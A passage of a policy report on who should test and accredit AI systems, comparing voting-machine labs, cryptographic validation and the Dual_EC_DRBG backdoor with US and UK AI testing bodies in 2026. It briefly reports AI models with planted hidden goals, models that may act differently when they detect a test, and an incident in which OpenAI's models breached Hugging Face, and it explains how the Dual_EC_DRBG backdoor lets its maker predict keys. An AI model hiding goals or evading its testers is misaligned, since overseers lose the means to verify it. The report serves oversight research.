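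Ciber improved its procedures but answered some of the commission's remaining complaints with only "TBD". In May 2007 Wyle announced that it had hired two former Ciber employees to help it win full accreditation. The Election Assistance Commission (2007) ended Ciber's application the next month because the company had not reported a change in key staff. New York had already stopped Ciber's work under a contract worth $3 million, according to Computerwoche's *New York halts e-voting machine testing*.

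Ciber returned sixteen months later, in October 2008, when the Election Assistance Commission's *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab* (2008) announced the lab's full accreditation. NIST had recommended it, and officials had observed Ciber's tests on site. Later that month, NVLAP and the commission suspended SysTest, which had passed in 2006, over its test methods, records and staff qualifications. SysTest regained its accreditation in 2009.

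Federal accreditors caught problems that the earlier approval process had missed for years, and they were willing to act against the largest laboratory. But they examined how the laboratories worked and did not check whether the machines those laboratories had passed were any good.

In 2007 California gave researchers led by the University of California the equipment and source code of three manufacturers' voting systems, all of which had passed federal testing. The researchers found ways to compromise all three. A review for Ohio that December also found serious flaws in systems that had passed. Manufacturers and some election officials objected that the researchers had the source code and didn't face the guards, seals and procedures of a real election.

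That is a fair objection to predicting that someone would steal an election, but it doesn't excuse the laboratories, which had the source code too. The 2002 test standard partly excuses them, because it had them check whether the code followed style rules more than whether an attacker could exploit it. A laboratory could have run and documented every required test and still passed an insecure machine.

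### Does government review solve the problem?

Cryptography laboratories have the same conflict of interest, since vendors choose and pay them, but NIST limits it. The government writes the test requirements, so a laboratory can't adopt a manufacturer's test plan as Ciber was suspected of doing. A laboratory may not test a module that it helped design, and government staff review every report.

This review partly reverses the usual incentive. A vendor wants its certificate soon, and reviewers return a careless report with questions that can add months to the wait, so a careful laboratory can be the better commercial choice. Vendor-paid laboratories also seem to find faults, since the early figures show security flaws in almost half the modules they tested.

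Reviewers can tell from a report that a laboratory left out a test, but not that a tester did it badly or stopped as soon as the product passed. A vendor gets through review faster with a laboratory that writes clear reports, but gains nothing from one that searches hard for unexpected weaknesses. This weak protection against half-hearted testing is a bigger drawback for AI, because finding what a model can do depends so much on how hard the tester tries.

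A public body could review AI testing more rigorously by demanding the harness's full logs and repeating some of the runs. If one in five of a laboratory's evaluations is poor, a random sample of five would include at least one poor evaluation about 67 per cent of the time, and a sample of ten about 89 per cent. The body would still need its own skilled testers to recognise a poor evaluation. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, from NTIA, the Commerce Department's communications agency, similarly argues that the government should build enough evaluation capacity to act as a backstop to private auditors.

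### AI companies hire their auditors

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that creates no new regulation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to which everyone reports. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December, but that no date is set for finishing an audit.

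The accord does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, a gap that Desai (2026) criticises in *Schellman CEO*. One developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls and agree on a narrow scope, while another could invite a thorough examination, and both would have kept their promise. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that, without rules, auditors who do the work properly will lose business to those who don't. Both commentators work in the audit industry and would benefit from rules that favour established firms, but Ciber's history suggests that they are right.

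The timing is also similar to that of the voting machines, when elections had to be held before NVLAP could accredit laboratories. The Election Assistance Commission could reject a laboratory under an interim standard, but nobody can reject the auditors that AI companies will hire this month.

### The clearinghouse and its rivals

The day before the companies signed, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposed a more demanding system. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them. AI companies that opted in would fund the auditors through fees paid to the clearinghouse. When a developer needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign the firm.

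This is close to the system that worked in Gujarat, except that the plants there could not opt out. A developer that expects a bad report can decline to join the clearinghouse, so the developers most in need of an audit are the most likely to stay away. Government buyers could change this by accepting only models audited through the clearinghouse. The proposal would also work better if the clearinghouse repeated a sample of the audits, as the researchers in Gujarat did with the measurements.

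The proposal cites a paper by Brundage and colleagues, who are more cautious about how auditors should be paid. They warn that auditors who compete for developers' contracts may end up approving developers without proper scrutiny. They mention insurers, levies and regulator-run funds as other possible sources of funding, but think there is too little evidence to recommend one. They recommend an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Governments would approve the standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they know the practical obstacles but also have an interest in the result.

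Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, a simpler fix that addresses only the funding.

The nonprofit Fathom promotes a competing idea, the independent verification organisation. In this model, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to work out how to test for them. A developer then chooses one of these organisations. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a version in which verified developers would get some legal protection if someone sued them over harm from a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, included a part on independent verification. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that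 California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory.

Competition between these organisations could produce better tests than a single agency would write. It could also bring back the Common Criteria problem, since each developer would choose its own examiner and a lenient one would make legal protection easier to get. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Supporters recognise the risk that developers will look for lenient evaluators. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* welcomes a framework from Anthropic that combines licensing and pooled funding with safeguards against this.

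### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope.

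Accreditation doesn't give laboratories more time or access. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators usually had a few weeks or less with a model, and rarely saw its training data or internal workings. People inside the company can learn how staff use the model and what went wrong in training, and could see evidence that it behaves differently when it detects a test.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. The METR staff have similar access but much less power. Bank examiners work for the government, and the bank can't ask them to leave, but no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep their assessors.

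| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who can end its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography laboratories | Vendor | Vendor, from an accredited list | Vendor can switch; NVLAP can withdraw accreditation |
| White House accord | Developer, in practice | Developer | Developer |
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through fees | Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse, as the accrediting body |
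| Verification organisations | Usually the developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer can switch; government can withdraw the licence |
| Embedded assessors | Donors or the developer | Developer | Developer |

METR has generally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it depends on them less than an ordinary auditor depends on its clients, but it still relies on them for access.

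An evaluator's right to publish may matter as much as who pays for the work. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so the public may never see what they found. For cryptographic modules, NIST publishes the certificate and a description of the module's security but not the laboratory's full report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit to the board, and sometimes to regulators, and having the auditor vouch for a public summary.

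An assessor that can publish its findings is somewhat protected from dismissal, because dropping it after a critical report would attract attention. This protection is weaker if the company can delay the report until after the model's release.

### What could an AI laboratory be accredited to do?

Laboratories are accredited for specific tests, and for most dangerous AI capabilities no agreed test exists. Kemmerer's guide advised planners to check, before starting a programme, whether accrediting laboratories for their test methods was technically feasible. In AI, feasibility depends on the test. Brundage and colleagues say there is no universally accepted set of criteria for auditing frontier AI, and *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to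 measure.

Some accreditation is already possible. Accredited firms can certify that a company manages AI according to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for policies, responsibilities and risk reviews. Certification shows that the company has a process for dealing with risks, but it reveals very little about what the company's model can do. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation has begun to accredit private testing firms. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* reports that the foundation will recognise firms for their ability to carry out technical tests for AI risks. Accrediting that ability is more realistic for routine checks on chatbots than for research into new ways to attack a computer network.

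A government could also accredit laboratories to run a particular test suite with a specified version of the harness and a set computing budget. Proficiency tests would suit this kind of accreditation, because two competent laboratories ought to get scores within a known margin of each other. Accreditation could also cover keeping test questions secret and containing agents, which assessors can check by inspecting the laboratory and trying to break in. AISI's own trouble with agents on the internet suggests that containment should be a condition of accreditation.

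ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory develop its own test methods if it shows that they work, and an accreditation body can approve a flexible scope so that the laboratory doesn't need permission for every change. This would suit AI much better than a fixed list of tests. But the accreditation body would need assessors who can judge new methods, and they would come from a very small field. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Given Ciber's experience, an accreditation body should also consider individual staff, because a small laboratory can lose most of its competence when two people leave.

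Proficiency tests can also cover open-ended work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. An accreditation body could plant different faults in different models and require laboratories to find a reasonable share of them.

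A laboratory that did well on a test with planted faults would have shown that it can find the kinds of faults people thought to plant. An accreditation body could honestly certify that, and that the laboratory runs a named suite correctly. It could not certify the laboratory to declare a frontier model safe, because nobody yet has a method for determining that a model is safe that an assessor could check.

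## Can a public testing body stay independent of industry, security agencies and politicians?

A public testing body doesn't need fees from the companies it tests, so it avoids the main conflict of interest that private laboratories have. But it still needs those companies to hand over their models, it often needs a security agency's experts, and politicians control its budget and choose its director. Any of these dependencies can lead to capture, where the body's decisions start to favour an interest it should be independent of.

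### Three kinds of capture

Industry influences a public testing body through expertise, access to models and jobs. Few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer or would like to. Suppose testers find that a new model reaches the payroll file in eight of ten simulated office networks, and the developer objects to their settings. If they publish anyway, the developer may provide its next model a week later than usual, which gives them a reason to spend another month discussing the settings instead. Testers who hope to work for the developer have a further reason to delay publication.

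A security agency gains influence over a testing body by knowing more than it does. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, employs far more experts on encryption and hacking than NIST does. Some of what these experts know is secret, so they can't always fully explain their recommendations. A civilian body must then either trust them or overrule people who probably know better. Because their advice is usually good, the civilian body is less likely to notice when it is bad.

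An elected government owns the testing body, so its influence is more direct than that of industry or security agencies. It can replace the director, change the budget and decide what the body publishes. Much of this is legitimate, because voters hold ministers responsible for what public bodies do. This influence becomes capture when ministers use those powers to alter or hide a technical finding.

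### How Dual_EC_DRBG got into a standard

The best-documented case of a security agency influencing NIST involves Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator. Encryption software needs numbers that nobody can guess. A generator starts from a secret number, called its state, and produces a long series of random-looking numbers from it. Anyone who learns the state can predict the rest of the series and work out the keys that the software makes from it.

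In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators. The NSA had promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, which used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a rule for adding points on such a curve. A computer can easily add a point to itself s times, even if s is enormous, but it is practically impossible to work out s from the result. In simplified form, the generator repeats two steps:

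new state = x(state × P)

output = x(new state × Q), without its first 16 bits

Here x means the horizontal coordinate of the point. The generator is reasonably safe if nobody knows how P and Q are related. But suppose the person who chose them made P equal to d × Q, where d is a secret number. That person can take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for its missing 16 bits, which gives a list of candidates for the point "new state × Q". Multiplying the right candidate by d gives "new state × P", whose horizontal coordinate is the generator's next state. The person can find the right candidate by comparing the predictions with the next output. An eavesdropper could get an output fairly easily, because web servers send some random numbers unencrypted at the start of a secure connection.

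The standard gave the values of P and Q but did not show how the NSA had chosen them. According to emails that later became public, a NIST cryptographer asked about this in 2004. A colleague working on the standard replied that Q was in effect the public key for a random private key, and that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of choosing it. There were other warnings. Before NIST published the standard, researchers in Norway and the Netherlands had shown that the generator's output was slightly biased. The generator was also far slower than the alternatives.

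### What the validation rules added

Vendors who distrusted the standard's default points, P and Q, could generate their own by a method that others could check. But a product that needed a FIPS 140-2 certificate had to use the defaults. Steve Marquess, who managed certification for the free encryption library OpenSSL, said in 2013 that the project had asked about using other points and was told it could not. Because federal agencies required the certificate, a vendor who switched to safer points could not sell them the product.

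OpenSSL's certified version also contained a bug that stopped Dual_EC_DRBG from working in normal use. The software passed validation anyway, and the bug apparently went unnoticed until late 2013, which suggests that few OpenSSL users had turned the generator on. But the security company RSA had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a widely used library. Reuters reported in December 2013, citing two unnamed sources, that RSA had done so under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

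### Exposure and reform

In August 2007, two Microsoft employees, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed at a cryptography conference how the backdoor could work. They did not accuse the NSA of building one, because only the person who chose the points would know whether d existed. NIST kept the generator in its standard for another six years.

In September 2013, the *New York Times* reported that memos leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator. It dropped Dual_EC_DRBG from a draft revision of the standard in April 2014 and published the final revision in 2015.

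The NSA has never confirmed that it had d, so the backdoor remains a strong suspicion. Michael Wertheimer, a former research director at the agency, wrote in 2015 that it was regrettable that the NSA had not dropped its support for the generator after the 2007 warning. The design was dangerous whatever the NSA intended. The firewall maker Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own Q, and in 2015 it discovered that somebody had secretly altered its code. The intruder had substituted a different Q, probably to read customers' traffic.

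NIST's advisory committee asked seven outside experts to review what had gone wrong. In July 2014 they recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and work more openly with outside researchers. Federal law requires NIST to consult the NSA. The experts thought NIST should keep doing so but must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it. They urged NIST to seek a change in the law if the requirement interfered with its independence.

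In 2016, NIST adopted a written process that committed it to seeking public comment and acknowledging contributions from NSA staff. It chose its new quantum-resistant algorithms through an open competition in which researchers from many countries attacked one another's designs. Congress kept the requirement that NIST consult the NSA. The reforms did not restore everyone's trust, and in 2022 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued NIST for records of the NSA's role in the competition.

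### The American testing centre since 2025

Since 2025, the history of NIST's AI testing centre has mostly been about political control. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

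The centre kept testing under its new name. It published critical evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. It also led a cross-government testing taskforce that included the NSA. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, more than 10 agencies were taking part by May 2026.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the centre, but replaced Burns within days. An unnamed Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had changed its mind before the hiring process was complete. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to Burns's ties to Anthropic,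 which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

One can reasonably object to putting a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing Anthropic's models, but the usual remedy is for that person to recuse themselves from decisions about Anthropic. Removing a director because the government is in a dispute with a company would be political capture, even if it also reduced the risk of industry capture.

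The new director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. In May the centre announced new voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models in classified environments and with safeguards reduced or removed. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* quotes Fall's view that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential. By then the centre had done more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. Later that month, the Commerce Department took the details of the agreements off its website without explanation, Transformer reports.

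### The order of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which moved some authority over AI testing to the security agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified benchmarking process to measure models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It also sets up a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using either process to create a compulsory licence.

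The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, and NIST has only a consultative role. The NSA's director decides which models the threshold covers after consulting several named officials, who don't include NIST's director.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the process to catch mistakes. The Dual_EC_DRBG case strengthens this objection. Shumow and Ferguson could find the flaw because NIST had published the algorithm, but outside researchers can't examine a classified benchmark.

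A week later, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the article named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Some officials reportedly thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

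On 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios. Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out that CAISI's reports had warned American companies about security flaws in Chinese models. He also took the order to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share the benchmark results with developers and researchers. The order is ambiguous on this point, but if Budd is right, the director controls the standard, the verdict and much of the evidence.

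The reported pause did not stop every publication. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model that anyone can download, is dated 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July. It found the model as capable at hacking as an American model released four months earlier. This result was unflattering for an administration that wanted to show American dominance, so there is no obvious sign that officials had softened the findings.

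Accurate reports can still mislead if officials choose which ones the public sees. In late 2024, under its original name, the centre published joint reports with AISI on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its best-known reports under the CAISI name were about Chinese models, so readers could learn a lot from them about the weaknesses of foreign products but very little about those of American ones.

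Fall resigned in July after three months. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department had not mentioned this when it announced Fall as the next director in April. *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* (Johnson) reports that Commerce gave no details about the circumstances of the resignation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but had not done so by early November.

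### The unreleased framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished its voluntary AI framework. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework is not. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. An unnamed White House official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

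On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text, the terms of participation and the participants' names, and on 1 September it sued them. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks only for unclassified records. It argues that a new model passes through the secret process every few weeks, so ordinary delays in releasing records would make them useless. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) also asks the administration to publish the framework. Its signatories include the left-wing consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute.

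CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still had not released the framework. The lawsuit produced 132 pages of records within about two weeks, but Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The Information reported that the administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy.

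Secrecy also favours the large companies that have read the rules, because smaller competitors can't prepare for a review whose terms they don't know. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the preview largely left out open-source developers. The government may not have intended to help the largest companies, but the result resembles industry capture.

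### A second renaming and an informal line to the White House

In the autumn of 2026 the centre changed its name again, to CAISSI. This followed a presidential order, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. The new name probably did little harm to the testing, but a measurement body looks less independent when it has to adopt a president's preferred term for what it measures.

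CAISSI officially reports to NIST's director, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September. But on 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also says the centre had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

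The informality of the centre's ties to the White House may matter more than their closeness. If the president formally moved the centre into the White House, Congress would know whom to question about a missing report. An informal request may leave no document, and NIST's director could remain officially responsible for decisions someone else made.

### The reasons for secrecy and closeness

The administration had security reasons for restricting publication. The *Journal* reported that the pause came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An attacker could learn from a detailed test report which model to use and what to try with it. Publishing the threshold could also help a developer train a model that scores just below it. The NSA knows things about foreign hackers that a civilian centre doesn't, so it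 should probably help write the tests.

These reasons justify hiding the tasks, the thresholds and some of the results. They are much less convincing for the framework, because its text is unclassified and at least three companies had seen a draft. The government could publish who takes part, how long a review lasts and what happens if the two sides disagree without helping anyone attack a network. OpenAI was more open about its own models' breach of Hugging Face in July. According to Protect Democracy, the company published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and METR and the research nonprofit Redwood Research published an independent analysis the same day.

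Closeness to the White House could help CAISI. Some people told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money than its present $10 million a year. It might also help the centre get its findings read. In June, the Commerce Department's export control office issued a directive that made Anthropic suspend worldwide access to two of its models within 90 minutes. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before, but that its results had little influence on the decision. Transformer describes a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If CAISI had reported to one of those advisers, its findings might at least have been read.

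This kind of influence depends on the adviser, though, who can bring a finding to the president's attention but can also keep it from everyone else. Industry figures also have access to the White House. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser, dropped his opposition to the June order only after its review period shrank from 90 days to 30. If those reports are right, moving the testers closer to the president could also bring them closer to the industry's allies.

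### AISI's position in Britain

Formally, the British institute is no more independent than the American one. It is part of a ministry, no statute protects it, and it relies on developers to hand over models voluntarily. When the institute took its present name in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. The ministry therefore oversees tests of Anthropic's models while hoping to benefit from using those models.

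AISI is also close to the prime minister and the intelligence services. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and Beaumont, who runs it, came from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Transformer describes these links as a source of influence for AISI. They could also make it easier for the prime minister or the intelligence services to put pressure on AISI, although there is no public evidence that this has happened.

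Relying on voluntary access has limited AISI's testing. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not let AISI test their models before release, five months after companies agreed to the idea at the Bletchley Park summit. The government's published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding. Access has improved a great deal since the Politico report, probably because AISI finds problems that developers want to fix. According to Transformer, the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

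AISI decides which of its results to publish. In February 2024, it said it would leave out proprietary and sensitive information and anything that might affect national security. When it published its first results in May 2024, it replaced the names of five models with colours. It found that all five were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get around their safeguards, but a hospital using one of them couldn't tell which results applied to its model.

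Later reports have named models. In July 2026 AISI also published an account of its own security failure, which a body mainly concerned with its image might have hidden. No public report shows a minister blocking an AISI finding. But AISI has not published a full report on every model it has tested, and outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished report contained dangerous details, embarrassed a developer or was never finished.

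The difference between the two countries therefore comes more from how ministers have behaved than from the law. A British government would face few legal obstacles if it wanted to treat AISI the way the White House has treated AISI's American counterpart.

### Which safeguards would have helped

Six safeguards might protect a testing body, but they would have had quite different effects on the Dual_EC_DRBG case and on the American centre.

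| Safeguard | Effect on Dual_EC_DRBG | Effect on the US centre in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence in law | Small, because NIST lacked expertise more than authority | Large, if the centre controlled publication |
| Fixed term for the director | None | Might have protected Burns |
| Duty to publish | Large, if it covered the origin of P and Q | Large |
| Open code | Helped outsiders find the flaw | Small for unreleased models |
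| Several funders | None | Small |
| Testing by another country | Depends on whether it did its own analysis | Moderate, and AISI already provided some |

**Independence in law.** Transformer reports that a bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the American centre's role into statute, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. This would make the centre harder to abolish. But a law that only lists the centre's duties would leave it inside the Commerce Department, where the secretary could still delay its reports. To prevent a repeat of the events of June 2026, the law would have to let the centre's director decide on publication.

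Legal independence would have helped less with Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST accepted the NSA's constants without being ordered to. It had the authority to refuse them, but too few cryptographers with the confidence to do so. The 2014 reviewers were right to put hiring near the top of their recommendations, and hiring experts would also help an AI centre argue with the NSA about hacking benchmarks.

A fixed five-year term, with dismissal only for misconduct, might have protected Burns if it had begun before the department changed its mind, but it could not have kept Fall from resigning. American law also offers less protection than it seems to. In 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission despite a statute that limited the grounds for removing them, and the court dispute took months. A director dismissed this way might eventually win but miss the chance to test several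 generations of models during the case.

**A duty to publish** is the safeguard that would probably have made the most difference, as long as ministers couldn't control when it applied. Britain's budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, has a legal duty to produce economic forecasts, but in September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without asking it for one. Parliament later passed a law that lets the watchdog publish its own assessment if a government does this again.

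For AI, the public release of a model could trigger a deadline of, say, 30 days for the testing body to publish what it had tested, the main results and the limits of the tests. A security agency could ask the body to remove particular details, but the body would have to note the removal in the report and name the agency. The body would also keep a public list of every model it had tested, so that anyone could spot a missing report. Under this rule, the White House could still have classified the hacking tasks, but pausing all reports would have broken the law.

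Developers might respond to a duty to publish by refusing to hand over models, since their cooperation is voluntary. The duty therefore works best with a legal right of access, or with a purchasing rule that excludes untested models from government contracts. The duty should also cover methods. If NIST had been required to explain where every constant in a standard came from, it would have had to press the NSA about Q or leave Dual_EC_DRBG out.

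**Open code.** Publishing the algorithm made the 2007 discovery possible, but it took six years and a leak to get the generator withdrawn. Openness helps only if somebody has to respond to what outsiders find. An open harness would let other laboratories repeat the GLM-5.2 assessment, because they can download the model, but they would need the developer's permission to repeat a test of an unreleased American model.

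A testing body with several funders is harder to threaten with budget cuts. But none of the American events seems to have involved such a threat, and the officials who reportedly stopped the reports didn't need one. Taking money from developers would increase the risk of industry capture unless a levy made the payments compulsory.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests using government-funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work. They would be independent of AI developers and could catch technical mistakes in the NSA's benchmarks. But they would be less able to resist pressure from the security agencies, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already has contracts with them.

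**Testing by another country.** AISI kept testing American models and publishing some of its findings while CAISI was reportedly under orders to stop, so Americans could still learn about some weaknesses in their own companies' products. To cut off that information, the White House would have to pressure the developers or an allied government, which is harder than instructing its own staff.

Testing by a second country protects against capture only if that country does its own work. The International Organization for Standardization also adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, so a buyer comparing the American and international standards would have found the same generator in both. Britain and the United States share intelligence closely, and their testing bodies share research under a formal agreement. If a third country with less to lose from a disagreement also tested the same models, the British and American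 results on hacking would be more convincing, because the two countries' security agencies have similar interests in that area.

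## What are the arguments for and against public ownership of the tests?

A government owns a test if it holds the rights to the software or the questions and is responsible for maintaining them. It can own tests that somebody else wrote or give away tests it wrote itself. Supporters of public ownership may mean a free harness like Inspect or a secret set of questions about weapons, and some of their arguments apply to only one of these.

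### Arguments for public ownership

The economic argument is that a harness is a public good, meaning that one organisation can use it without leaving less for others, and its maker can't easily restrict it to paying users. Suppose a well-maintained harness would save ten testing organisations £200,000 each a year and cost £1.2 million a year to maintain. Together they would save £2 million, but none would pay the whole bill alone, and each would rather let the others pay. On this argument, the government should maintain the harness if no single organisation has enough reason to. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, come close to this view when they advise government institutes to support outside evaluators with tools such as Inspect.

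Companies do maintain some public goods together, though. Most of the work on the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, comes from programmers paid by companies that depend on Linux. AI developers have less reason to pay for software that finds dangers in their own products, so the public-goods argument still holds, but it only supports government funding, and a grant might work as well as ownership. The argument also applies less well to hidden questions, because they lose value as more organisations see them.

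One argument for public ownership is that some tests require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer would help somebody build a weapon, a tester has to know what works. Some of that knowledge is classified, and most companies can't lawfully hold it, so a government has to write part of the test and mark the answers. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives the example of Anthropic, which has worked since early 2024 with the agency responsible for the US nuclear arsenal to assess its models for nuclear risks.

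*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a January 2025 policy memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, warns against overestimating how often testers need a security clearance. Many tests of biological risk measure whether a model can advise on laboratory methods or work out why an experiment failed, and neither requires secret information. The memo accepts that private organisations can't work with the most sensitive material in some fields. The secrecy argument for public ownership is therefore strongest for nuclear weapons and weaker for biology. It is probably weaker for hacking too, since private companies employ many of the best security experts.

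Another argument for public ownership is that a regulator without its own tests has to rely on what the maker reports, and makers have commercial reasons to report late or leave things out. Egan and colleagues give the example of Google, which promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on what its systems could do. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it took three weeks to publish a brief document and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation.

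A regulator can supervise private testers instead of owning the tests, as American regulators do for radio devices. But unlike radio tests, most tests for dangerous AI capabilities aren't standardised. A stronger objection to public ownership is that a test is useless without a model to run it on. Neither AISI nor CAISI can force a developer to hand over a model, so a legal right of access might help them more than another test suite would.

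The last argument for public ownership is that people who build tests learn to judge other people's. A government will have to judge private tests whether or not it builds its own, so it should build some for practice. Stein and colleagues recommend that public institutes gain expertise by testing models themselves. They found that, after years of access, public bodies in aviation and healthcare had learned enough to write standard guidelines and later pass some of the auditing to private firms.

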